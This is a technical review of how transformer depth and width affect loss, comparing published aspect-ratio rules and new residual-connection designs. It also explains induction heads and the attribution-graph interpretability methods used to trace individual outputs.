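No theory yet predicts the best ratio of 64. Superposition and averaging can explain why the loss falls as 1/m and 1/ℓ, but Liu and Gore had to fit c_m and c_ℓ to the losses of trained models. They expect both constants to change with the data and with details such as the activation function and the type of attention. They found a best ratio of 37 ± 7 for the Pythia models, compared with 64.4 ± 5.8 for Chinchilla. Because the optimum is flat, using a ratio of 64 when the best is 37 would add less than 4 per cent to the size-dependent loss.

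Such fits have a further weakness, since designers usually increase depth and width together. Suppose every model in a family has m = 64ℓ. The two terms then combine into one:

c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = (c_m/64 + c_ℓ)/ℓ

The losses of these models determine only the value of the bracket. The Chinchilla coefficients make it 8.93, but so do c_m = 191 and c_ℓ = 5.95, for which the best aspect ratio is 16 instead of 64. Both pairs would fit the family equally well but imply opposite conclusions about whether the models should be deeper.

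This happens with Farseer, a family of models in which width is exactly proportional to depth. Liu and Gore point out that the two coefficients can't be separated using its losses. The Chinchilla models vary more in shape, so they provide some information, but they cluster near a single ratio of width to depth. Liu and Gore obtained the margin of 5.8 by resampling the same models, which adds no information about shapes that weren't trained.

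Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied the same problem for parameters and training tokens. They proved that if tokens are always a fixed multiple of parameters, and the exponents for parameters and tokens are nearly equal, the two coefficients are practically impossible to determine separately. They also trained about 1,900 small models, and fits to more varied combinations of parameters and tokens predicted the losses of held-out models better in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. Their proofs don't cover depth and width, but the analogy is close because Liu and Gore set the exponents for width and depth to exactly the same value.

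A better estimate of the best ratio would therefore require training models with deliberately poor shapes, such as ratios of 10 and 500, at several sizes. Developers have little other reason to train such models.

### Depth as the logarithm of width

Other researchers have proposed rules in which the best aspect ratio changes with model size. In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues started from expressivity, which they measured by how strongly the output can depend on combinations of inputs. They analysed transformers without softmax, ReLU or normalisation.

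Their measure, the separation rank, is defined by dividing the input tokens into two halves, A and B. It is the smallest number of products needed to write the output as a sum of products, each a function of A alone times a function of B alone. For example, a × b has rank 1, while a + b has rank 2 because it equals a × 1 + 1 × b. A function with a higher rank can model more complicated dependence between the halves.

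Every attention layer multiplies together three versions of its input (the query, the key and the value), so each extra layer triples the number of inputs that a single term can combine. Levine and colleagues proved that the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ while the depth ℓ is below log₃ m, where m is the width. Beyond that threshold, the width limits further growth, and the logarithm grows roughly as m × ℓ, so doubling the depth helps about as much as doubling the width. At GPT-3's width, the threshold is fewer than nine layers.

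To test this on ordinary transformers, Levine and colleagues trained models with 6 to 48 layers and about 1 million to 600 million parameters. Small models did better with fewer layers, and larger models with more. For each pair of neighbouring depths, such as 12 and 18, they found the width at which the shallower model began to lose to a deeper one of the same size. The results fitted a line closely:

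ln m = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ

The best depth grows only with the logarithm of the width, and doubling the width raises the best depth by about 12 layers. Extending the line to 175 billion parameters gives 80 layers and a width of 13,500, which would make GPT-3 too deep. The smaller GPT-3 models would be too shallow. For example, the one with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers, while the line gives 60. For a trillion parameters, the line gives 95 layers and a width of 30,100.

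The theory supports the form of this rule better than its numbers. In the theory, the threshold width triples with every added layer. In the experiments it grew by only 6 per cent per layer, so the fitted slope of log width against depth is about 20 times smaller than predicted. The theory also doesn't explain why very deep small models did worse than shallow ones instead of equally well. The recommendation for a trillion parameters therefore depends on extending a line through six points to a model over a thousand times larger than any in the experiments.

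### Rules that depend on the data

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a rule for a much simpler problem that can be solved almost completely. Each text contains examples of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear relationship, and a transformer with simplified attention has to predict the output for a new input. In the solution, each layer acts like one step of gradient descent on the examples in the text, so a model with ℓ layers takes ℓ steps.

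Whether depth helps depends on how the inputs vary. If they have the same statistics in every text, and the texts are long, one layer is enough, because the model can store those statistics in its weights. If the directions in which the inputs vary most change from text to text, the model can't store them in advance, and more layers lower the loss however long the texts are.

In this second case, suppose the k-th most variable direction of the inputs has a variance of about 1/k^ν. A model of width m can keep about m directions, and the least variable of these has a variance of about 1/m^ν. Gradient descent learns a direction in a number of steps roughly inversely proportional to its variance. The model therefore needs about m^ν steps to use all the directions it keeps, so the best depth is proportional to m^ν.

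With ν = 1, depth and width should grow in proportion, as in Liu and Gore's rule. With ν = 2, the number of layers should quadruple when the width doubles. In this model, the data determine the exponents as well as the coefficients; Liu and Gore deny that this is true of language models. Bordelon and colleagues call theirs a toy model and say its main limitation is that it covers only linear regression with linear attention. They also trained models with ordinary attention and found that depth still helped, but they did not estimate ν for text.

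Sun and colleagues also found, by training language models, that the best depth grows faster than the best width. They compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters. The shape with the lowest validation loss had 6 layers at 300,000 parameters, 20 at 10 million, 24 at 20 million and 40 at 50 million, although the fitted curve gives 32 layers at 50 million. These models predict single bytes instead of tokens, and Sun and colleagues did not tune the training separately for each depth. They say their results don't amount to a rule for large models.

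Fahim and Karim favour the opposite approach and advise against going deeper than about 2.43 ln m layers. The table gives the depth implied by each numerical rule at two sizes, assuming N = 12m²ℓ.

| Rule | Depth at 50 million parameters | Depth at 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed aspect ratio of 64 | 10 | 152 |
| ln m = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ | 20 | 80 |
| Depth proportional to N^0.46 | 32 | about 1,350 |
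| At most 2.43 ln m layers | 15 | 25 |

The rules for choosing the aspect ratio differ by a factor of about three at 50 million parameters and by a factor of more than 50 at GPT-3's size. They even disagree on whether the ratio should rise, fall or stay the same as models grow. This is hard to settle because the loss changes little near the optimum. At a trillion parameters, the fixed ratio gives 272 layers and Levine and colleagues' rule gives 95, but by Liu and Gore's formula the 95-layer model's loss would be only about 0.012 nats higher.

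### A 64-layer model that lost to a 32-layer one

*The Depth Delusion* reports a much larger penalty for depth. Fahim and Karim trained 30 transformers, including two with about 7 billion parameters. Of those two, the one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, while the one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 reached 2.417, which is 0.119 nats higher. They attribute the difference to vanishing gradients in the earliest layers, which they call gradient starvation.

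Their five models with about a billion parameters help show how unusual this result is. For each model, the table gives the measured difference in loss from the best model, and the difference calculated from Liu and Gore's formula with the Chinchilla coefficients.

| Shape | Aspect ratio | Measured difference (nats) | Difference from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
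| 24 layers, width 1,792 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 layers, width 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 64 layers, width 1,152 | 18 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 80 layers, width 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |

The best of the five has an aspect ratio close to 64, which agrees with Liu and Gore. But the two deepest models did about twice as badly as their narrow width would explain. The disagreement is sharper at 7 billion parameters, because the two aspect ratios, 128 and 44, lie on either side of 64. By the formula, the 64-layer model should be ahead by 0.004 nats. Nearly all of the 0.119 must therefore come from something other than the trade-off between width and depth, which could be depth itself or the way Fahim and Karim trained the models.

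They ran each shape once. Using the same random seed for every run doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, as they argue it does, because matrices of different sizes still get different starting weights. Their margins of error come from fluctuations near the end of a single run, so they leave out the variation between runs. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.119. When Levine and colleagues trained 11 of their smaller models three times each, the losses agreed to about the third digit. Chance could more easily explain another main result of the single-run study, that a model of width 512 did worse with 24 layers (3.468) than with 16 (3.435). With 32 layers the loss fell again, to 3.441, which is odd if extra layers raise the loss.

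The learning rate is a more serious problem. Fahim and Karim list one peak value, 0.0003, for all the models, and they report a comparison of learning rates only for a 16-layer model. Doubling the rate to 0.0006 raised that model's loss from 3.05 to 3.15 nats, nearly as much as the supposed penalty for depth. Everett found that the highest stable learning rate falls as networks get deeper, so a value that suits 16 layers may be too high for 64. But the best rate also falls with width, so the shared value could have hurt the wider model too. Without a separate search for each shape, we can't tell how much of the gap the shared learning rate caused.

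The paper also gives the 64-layer model 6.38 billion parameters and a width of 2,816 in one place, but 7.08 billion and a width of 2,896 in another. Fahim and Karim say it has 480 million fewer parameters than its rival in one passage and 160 million more in another. The 6.38-billion version fits their formula for counting parameters. If that version is right, the model's smaller size accounts for only about 0.01 nats of the gap by Kaplan and colleagues' law. The batch size is also unclear, which matters because the best learning rate depends on it. At the stated 262,144 tokens per step, the 67,000 steps in the training log would cover about 18 billion tokens, but the reported computation implies about 140 billion.

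The proposed limit on depth doesn't fit the results well either. The best model with about 3 billion parameters has 40 layers and a width of 2,432, but the limit at that width, 2.43 ln m, is only 19 layers. Fahim and Karim use the same logarithmic rule to conclude that GPT-3 is about four times too deep. But a power law, 2.06 × m^0.44, fits their gradient measurements much better than a logarithm does. Under their definition of critical depth, the power law would put the limit at about 130 layers for GPT-3, which has 96, and about 69 for the 64-layer model that did worse.

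Their claim that width should grow 2.8 times faster than depth has a simpler fault. They derive it from a loss that depends on depth and width only through m²ℓ, so all shapes with the same N have the same loss, and the loss can't favour one over another.

### Telling a depth penalty from poor tuning

A deeper transformer, like He and colleagues' image networks, could match a shallower one of the same width by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. If a 24-layer model of width 512 really does worse than a 16-layer one on text that neither has seen, the most likely cause is that training failed to find weights as good as the copy. Better training could then, in principle, close the gap.

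At a fixed N, the deeper model is also narrower, so its loss can be higher even when both models are tuned as well as possible. An experiment has to separate this effect from the effects of training. One could train a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 and another with 64 layers and a width of 2,896, which have almost exactly the same N outside the embeddings. Both would see the same text in the same order. For each shape, the experimenters would try enough learning rates to find one that is too low, one that is too high and the best one in between, then repeat the best run with several seeds. They would also tune the weight decay and the size of the initial weights, since the best values of these can change with depth.

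If poor tuning caused the gap, the gap should nearly disappear once each model has its own best settings. If about 0.12 nats remained across several seeds, the penalty would be real for this architecture and amount of training, and Liu and Gore's formula would be wrong for two ordinary shapes. A second set of runs with CompleteP would test whether rescaling the layers' outputs removes any remaining gap. Recording the gradients at every layer would show whether the early layers of the 64-layer model receive too little signal, and whether fixing that closes the gap.

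The same experiment would take much less compute with a billion parameters, where Fahim and Karim reported an even larger gap, 0.157 nats between 24 and 80 layers. Dey and colleagues' 179-layer model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was narrower than Fahim and Karim's deepest model and had more than twice as many layers, yet with CompleteP its deficit was less than a third as large. The two teams used different data and different amounts of text, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the reported penalty for depth comes from the training settings.

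## How connections between layers change the useful depth

The rules for choosing depth and width are based mostly on losses from transformers in which each layer adds its output to a single residual stream. Several developers have now replaced that addition, and some of the new designs perform best in shapes that would be too deep for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

### Why later layers change the stream less

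In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a name to the weak contribution of late layers in Pre-LN models. They removed single layers from Qwen 3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested the results on MMLU. Removing a late layer usually made little difference and sometimes raised the score. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, removing late layers did the most harm. Because BERT differs from the others in many ways, they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation was placed, and found the same contrast.

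A short calculation shows how Pre-LN could cause this. Each branch takes in a normalised copy of the stream, so the size of its output doesn't depend on how large the stream has become. Suppose that the embedding and every layer's output have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The stream entering layer k then has length √k, and layer k changes it by

1/√k

of its length. Layer 4 changes it by half, and layer 100 by a tenth. If all the outputs pointed the same way, the stream would have length k, and layer 100 would change it by only a hundredth.

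The stream's growth rate in practice is less clear. Sun, Song and colleagues say its variance grows exponentially, but they prove only that the growth lies between linear and exponential. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, so the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. Any of these rates would weaken the later layers, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirms in controlled experiments that deeper Pre-LN models use their layers less effectively.

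Sun, Song and colleagues propose a correction called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer k by 1/√k. The input to layer 64, for example, is scaled to an eighth of its size. By their formula, the variance then grows only in proportion to depth. The change adds no parameters, and it lowered the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

The correction probably does not achieve this by making late layers more useful. In the simple calculation above, layer 100 would now add a vector of length 0.1 to a stream of length 2.5, changing it by 4 per cent instead of 10. Training can enlarge the weights to compensate, so these figures apply only at the start of training. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that trained models with LayerNorm Scaling used their late layers no more than ordinary models did, and performed more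 of their computation in early layers.

### Several streams instead of one

Researchers at ByteDance proposed a larger change in *Hyper-Connections* (2024). Their design keeps several residual streams, usually four, each with the full width m. Every attention or feed-forward branch F then works as follows. The model first combines the streams x₁ to x₄ into one input:

h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄

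The branch processes h as usual. The model then mixes the four streams and adds the branch's output to each of them, in different amounts:

xᵢ′ = cᵢ₁x₁ + cᵢ₂x₂ + cᵢ₃x₃ + cᵢ₄x₄ + bᵢF(Norm(h))

Each branch has 24 weights: four to read from the streams, four to write to them and 16 to mix them. Each weight has a fixed part, set by training, and a part that depends on the current token. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together.

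Hyper-connections let a transformer carry four times as many numbers from layer to layer as each branch computes with. In an ordinary transformer, these two widths are the same. Because the branches don't get wider, hyper-connections add only about 0.3 million parameters to a 24-layer model with 405 million.

*xHC* (2026) explains that the effects of the 16 mixing weights multiply across layers, so they can amplify a signal or make it vanish, a problem that plain residual connections had solved. DeepSeek's variant, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), prevents this by making all 16 weights positive and each row and column of the weight matrix sum to one. It does this approximately, using Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the rows and columns in turn, typically 20 times. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, plus the branch's output, so mixing can't enlarge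 the signal.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used mHC in its V4-Pro model. The mixing may matter less than its designers expected, because *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier work in which models kept most of their quality without it.

### A choice among earlier outputs

Moonshot AI's Kimi team took another approach in *Attention Residuals* (2026). Their model stores the embedding v₀ and the output vᵢ of every earlier branch separately, without adding them up. Each branch has a learned query vector w, which gives every stored vector a score:

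sᵢ = w · Norm(vᵢ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the branch takes in the weighted sum of the stored vectors. If three vectors score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The stored vectors differ from token to token, so the weights do too. All the queries start at zero, so training begins with a plain average.

In a trained 16-layer model, most of the weight usually went to the immediately preceding output, but the embedding received some throughout, and a few layers drew on much earlier outputs. Access to those earlier outputs seems to matter. The loss was 1.737 with attention residuals, but 1.764 when branches could use only the embedding and the last eight outputs, barely better than the 1.766 with ordinary connections. When the weights didn't depend on the token, the loss was 1.749.

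Storing every output takes memory. A simple implementation triples the activations that a large training run must keep, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with attention residuals. To save memory, the Kimi team also designed a block version, which adds up the outputs within each of about eight blocks and applies attention to the block totals. The block version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a 48-billion-parameter mixture of experts, it raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4, but the MMLU score rose only from 73.5 to 74.6.

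Kimi K3 uses the block version. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that the model's 93 layers form eight blocks, so each branch draws on at most nine vectors.

### Ten designs at the same size

All these designs lower the loss, but that doesn't show that they make depth more useful. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested this directly in *DepthBench* (September 2026). They trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each on 8 billion tokens, in shapes from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. The designs were Pre-LN, both kinds of hyper-connections, both kinds of attention residuals, four changes to normalisation, and MoDA, whose attention also covers keys and values from earlier layers.

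They tried several learning rates for nearly every design, and within each of these designs, the same rate worked best for every shape. The table shows the validation loss of three designs.

| Design | 16 layers, width 1,216 | 32 layers, width 896 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

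The Pre-LN result is close to the 0.019-nat rise in loss that Liu and Gore's formula predicts with the Chinchilla coefficients. The other two designs instead kept improving up to 70 layers, where the aspect ratio is only 9. Their best ratio at this size must therefore be far below the 64 that fits the Chinchilla models.

Neither smaller embeddings nor extra computation explains this trend. The narrow models have smaller embeddings, but the trend persisted when Wang, Huang and colleagues held the parameters outside the embeddings at about 300 million. By their formula, a 32-layer model does 7 or 8 per cent more computation per training token than a 16-layer one, but Pre-LN had nearly the same increase and still got worse.

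LayerNorm Scaling, the other normalisation designs (including KEEL) and MoDA gained little or nothing from depth. Yet Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, had trained KEEL with up to 1,024 layers and found it better than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 layers up. Being able to train a very deep network is evidently not enough to make depth the best use of a fixed number of parameters.

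The Kimi team's own experiments on shape showed a much smaller shift. Across 25 shapes with equal computation and about 230 million active parameters, attention residuals lowered the best aspect ratio from about 60 to about 45. Those models were mixtures of experts, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies' results still conflict on how deep a model with attention residuals should be.

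### Skipping and swapping layers

Wang, Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that later layers depended on earlier ones. They skipped one layer, measured how much this changed what a later layer added, and divided the change by the normal size of that addition. In a second test they swapped two layers and measured the relative change in loss. To keep the first few layers from dominating the results, they counted only pairs in the last three quarters of the network. These are the results for 32 layers:

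| Design | Pairs with a skipping score above 0.45 | Pairs with a swapping score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 16% | 46% |

The layers of the two newer designs are much less interchangeable, so ensemble averaging may describe Pre-LN models better than it describes these. But the scores don't directly measure usefulness. With attention residuals, a swapped layer also gets its input through a query trained for another position, which alone could raise the loss. When the researchers deleted single layers and tested the models on simple science questions, hyper-connections behaved much like Pre-LN, and most later layers mattered only a little.

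### Why the constrained versions gain less from depth

The designs that DeepSeek and Moonshot used did not improve steadily with depth. Block attention residuals reached their lowest loss, 2.715, with 20 layers, and the loss rose to 2.730 with 32. mHC did best with 24 layers.

In the block version, the early layers gave almost no weight to the running total of recent outputs and kept taking in the embedding instead, so they worked more in parallel than in sequence. This affected the first 2 layers of the 16-layer model, the first 5 of the 24-layer model and the first 8 of the 32-layer model. All three models had eight blocks, so the deeper models had longer blocks. K3's blocks contain about 12 layers each, three times as many as the longest in DepthBench. Repeating the measurement on K3 would show whether its early layers have the same problem.

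For mHC, the likely cause is the averaging that keeps it stable. If each mixing step keeps 90 per cent of each of two streams and takes 10 per cent from the other, the difference between them shrinks to 0.8 of its size at every step. After the 64 steps of a 32-layer model, less than a millionth of the original difference is left. New outputs create new differences, but those from early layers fade. Wang, Huang and colleagues estimated that, out of a possible four independent routes, the combined mixing left 1.4 to 1.7 open with mHC and 2.5 to 2.8 without the constraint.

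A weaker preference for depth doesn't make these versions worse models. With 20 layers, the block version had a slightly lower loss than full attention residuals had with 32. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models of the same size on 50 billion tokens, and the block version again beat the full one, with a perplexity of 12.12 against 12.35. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.)

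### Different preferences at 1.6 billion parameters

DepthBench also includes three larger shapes, each with about 1.6 billion parameters: 28 layers of width 2,048, 40 of width 1,728 and 54 of width 1,504. Full attention residuals still improved with depth. Hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit, and one hyper-connection run at 500 million parameters had already failed when its gradients exploded. Wang, Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every design at 1.6 billion parameters, without a new search, and suspect that hyper-connections needed finer tuning.

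González-Martínez and colleagues found the opposite change in their own design, Linear Depth Memory. It keeps the ordinary stream and adds a small matrix that stores a compressed record of earlier outputs. Each branch adds what it retrieves from this matrix to its usual input. Under DepthBench's training conditions, the design performed best at moderate shapes with 400 million parameters. With 1.6 billion, its perplexity fell steadily as depth increased from 28 layers to 54, and it was the lowest of the tested designs at every shape.

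Results from the smaller models favored great depth for hyper-connections and moderate depth for Linear Depth Memory, but results from the larger models do not support either preference. Because the larger models were tested with only three shapes and one learning rate, we can't tell whether size itself changed the preferred depth or whether the settings suited one design better than the other.

### From 48 layers to 512

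Other experiments keep the width fixed and add layers, so the deeper models also have more parameters. They test whether extra layers help at all, which is an easier test than DepthBench's. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, trained very narrow models with 48 to 512 layers and 18 million to 111 million parameters. Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, although it beat Pre-LN on average in the paper's tests of a more conventional 1.3-billion-parameter model. Post-LN failed to train with 192 or more layers.

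Models using LayerRoPE improved almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer normalises the stream and then multiplies each of its m numbers by a learned scale factor. LayerRoPE replaces each layer's separate factors with one shared set, adjusted by a simple function of the layer's number. It also rescales what each branch adds to the stream. In the trained models, later branches took in weaker signals and added stronger ones, and the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary model.

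This is good evidence that a growing stream isn't harmful in itself. The harm seems to depend on whether a layer's output grows enough to keep its influence. However, the parameter counts imply a width of only about 130, so the deepest model had roughly four times as many layers as numbers in its stream. Srivastava and Kanan also trained each 512-layer model only once at the shared learning rate.

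*Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary model of width 512 improved with every doubling of depth from 8 layers to 128, but the last doubling helped less than the earlier trend predicted. The paper's design carries a stream twice as wide between blocks of ordinary layers and normalises it after each block. With eight blocks, this design stayed close to the trend through 128 layers.

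### What extra depth costs to run

Even when depth lowers the loss at a fixed number of parameters, the deeper model needs more computation and memory to run. The computation inside attention and the memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens both grow with depth times width. If m²ℓ stays fixed, that product grows as √ℓ. It rises from 19,456 for DepthBench's 16-layer shape to 44,800 for its 70-layer shape, a factor of 2.3.

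Wang, Huang and colleagues found that the narrower shape needed about 4.4 trillion arithmetic operations per 4,096-token passage, compared with about 3.0 trillion for the wider one. GPU time rose more steeply, partly because narrow layers use less of a GPU's capacity. Full attention residuals needed the most memory, and hyper-connections took the most time.

The new connections also move more data. The Kimi team counts 3m numbers read and written per branch for an ordinary connection, 5.5m for the block version, 24m for the full version and 34m for mHC with four streams. Wang, Lu and colleagues put mHC at 17m after optimisation. In their tests of a 20-layer model, mHC trained at 86 per cent of the ordinary model's speed and block attention residuals at 94 per cent. Because of the extra data movement and slower training, a developer might accept a version that gains less from depth. The Kimi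 team also warns that the deeper optimum in its experiments is not a recommendation for deployed models.

### Rules that hold for one design

A rule for the best depth therefore needs to specify the design and model size it was measured on. The ratio of 64 comes from models with ordinary residual connections, and DepthBench's Pre-LN models fit it reasonably well. That ratio would have been badly wrong for full attention residuals at 400 million parameters, even though that design adds only about 0.1 million parameters and leaves the attention and feed-forward parts unchanged.

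It isn't clear that K3 works better with 93 layers than it would with K2's 61. Adding layers seems sensible for a design that favours depth, but K3 uses the block version, which did better with 20 layers than with 32 in DepthBench. K3 is also a mixture of experts thousands of times larger than the models in DepthBench, so that result may not apply to it. To find out, Moonshot would have to compare the two depths at several model sizes, using K3's own connections, and check that the better depth stays the same as the models grow.

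## What can be explained about a single output

Researchers have to trace steps inside a trained network to find out how it arrived at a particular word, because comparing a model of 61 layers with one of 93 would not show this. Their clearest success is explaining a small mechanism that continues repeated patterns, and the number of layers is part of that explanation.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

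Suppose a model has taken in "Aunt Sally sang. Aunt" and must predict the next token. An induction head raises the probability of "Sally", the token that followed "Aunt" last time. It depends on a second attention head in a lower layer, called a previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the position after it:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
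| 1 | Aunt | nothing |
| 2 | Sally | "the token before was Aunt" |
| 3 | sang | "the token before was Sally" |
| 4 | . | "the token before was sang" |
| 5 | Aunt | "the token before was a full stop" |

The induction head then computes a query from the token "Aunt" at position 5. This query matches the key of any position whose previous token is "Aunt". Only position 2 qualifies, so the head copies "Sally" from there into the residual stream at position 5, and the unembedding converts this into a higher score for "Sally".

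A single layer can't follow this procedure. Its keys come straight from the embeddings, so the key at position 2 would be the same if the text began "Uncle Sally". The query could match the earlier "Aunt" at position 1, but the value there contains nothing about "Sally". Feed-forward parts don't help because they work at one position at a time.

### Why one layer would have to be enormous

In the induction heads task, a model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. A single layer might still manage this in some other way, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that it can do so only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text.

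The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. A sender has k bits, and a receiver wants one of them, but the sender doesn't know which. The sender must transmit at least k bits. With fewer, two different k-bit strings would produce the same message, and the receiver would sometimes get a wrong answer.

Now let the two of them build a text together. The receiver puts a symbol before each of the sender's bits, a question mark before the wanted bit and a zero before the others, and adds a final question mark. If the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the receiver wants the second, the text is

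0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?

The correct output at the last position is the token after the earlier question mark, which is the wanted bit, 0.

In a one-layer transformer, attention at the last position computes a weighted average over all positions. Each position's key and value depend only on its own token and place, and both people know that the last token is a question mark. The sender can therefore work out the average and the total weight for the positions of the k bits alone. For each head, that is m numbers for the average and one for the weight. The receiver combines them with the terms for the other positions, finishes the calculation and gets the bit. With h heads and p bits of precision, the message has about C × h × m × p bits, where C is a constant. It must have at least k, and the text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

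h × m × p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C)

The argument fails with a second layer because the keys at the sender's positions then depend on what the first layer copied from the receiver's symbols. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits of precision. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives an explicit construction.

The bound constrains real models less than one might expect. At GPT-3's size, with 96 heads and 16-bit numbers, h × m × p is about 19 million, while GPT-3 takes in at most 2,048 tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer of that width. Training experiments give more direct evidence. Sanford and colleagues cite work by Alberto Bietti's group in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones learned it.

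### Tracing one prompt through a large model

Researchers found induction heads by studying very small transformers. For larger models, a team at Anthropic developed the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what those parts will output, so it can replace them, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives. The transcoder's features are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

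The substitute is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. The team therefore corrects it for each prompt by adding error terms that make up the difference at every layer. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original. After these changes, the input to a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

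contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of weight 0.2 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 0.6. The team works backwards from the output token in this way and discards features and tokens that have little influence on it. With the usual settings, this removes about nine tenths of them, and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20 per cent. A researcher then groups related features by hand.

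The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues test by intervening on that model. In one experiment, they asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. Haiku had evidently chosen a candidate rhyme before writing the second line. The team found such features in about half the poems they tried.

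### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but readers can't reliably infer from them how often an output can be explained.

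The error terms make part of the gap measurable. They influence features in the graph, but nothing in the graph explains them. In the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important parts of an average graph. But only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a path can't be traced past an error term. For one prompt, a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, almost everything at the scrambled words was error, and the team couldn't find out what had led Haiku to refuse.

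The substitute may also compute the right values in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

The number of steps in a graph depends on the choice of substitute, so we can't use it to count how many layers the original network needed. When several layers repeat or amplify the same step, a cross-layer transcoder tends to merge them into one feature. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

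Fixing the attention weights hides even more. The team gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it answered "Sally". The graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but did not show why attention had gone to that word, so it left out induction, one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key, and researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

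For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the list included both steps of induction, in a more elaborate form than the textbook one. Some heads copied "Aunt" to the first "Sally" because a first name there matched a title before it. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The team had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all the heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones fail. The method doesn't automatically explain why the heads didn't attend to the other words.

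Anthropic released a version of the tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, lists support for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

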